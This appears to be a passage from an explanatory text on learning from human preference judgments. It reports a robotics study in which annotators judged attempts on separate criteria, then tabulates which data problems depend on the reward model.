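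Torne and colleagues instead let annotators name criteria in their own words, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better attempt on each. In the toast task, annotators made more than 1,477 judgments on 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 different labels. The researchers trained a reward model to score each criterion and a policy to act according to those scores. Across four real tasks, with 20 attempts per method on each, this policy outperformed the best alternative by an average of 38 percentage points. The alternatives included a policy trained in the same way on judgments of which attempt was better overall.

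Judging each pair on separate criteria also gives the program more labels per pair, which could explain the better results. A control in simulation tested this by using equal numbers of comparisons. Separate criteria still did much better for placing a nut on a peg quickly, scoring 1.19 against 0.73 on a measure of speed and success. For rearranging objects, the success rates of 84% and 79% were too close to distinguish. Separate criteria therefore help most when an overall verdict would hide something the policy needs to learn.

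Both versions had a reward model, so the improvement came from changing the verdicts. The overall verdicts would be just as ambiguous for a direct method trained on them. The table shows which problems in this section depend on the reward model.

| Problem | Where it starts | What removing the reward model does |
|---|---|---|
| A saved reward can't train a new policy | Reward model and the data it learned from | Removes the problem, but also the chance to reuse a reward |
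| Reinforcement learning exploits a score that is too high | Reward model | Removes this search, but direct training can still go too far |
| Preferred behaviour becomes less probable | Loss that compares only ratios | Can introduce the problem |
| Nobody has judged some kinds of behaviour | Choice of pairs | Leaves it in place |
| One verdict mixes several criteria | Question put to the judge | Leaves it in place |
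| Judges miss part of what happened | What the judge can see | Leaves it in place |
| Judges disagree | Choice of judges | Leaves it in place |

A reward model can reduce or worsen problems in the data. It can average out some disagreement between judges and score attempts that nobody has judged, though those scores may be wrong. But it can't restore information that the judge never had. The drone annotator could see the shape of a loop but not the thrust or energy it took, and a different camera angle might have changed their answers. A direct method trained on those 1,000 answers could just as easily produce a loop that looks smooth and wastes energy.
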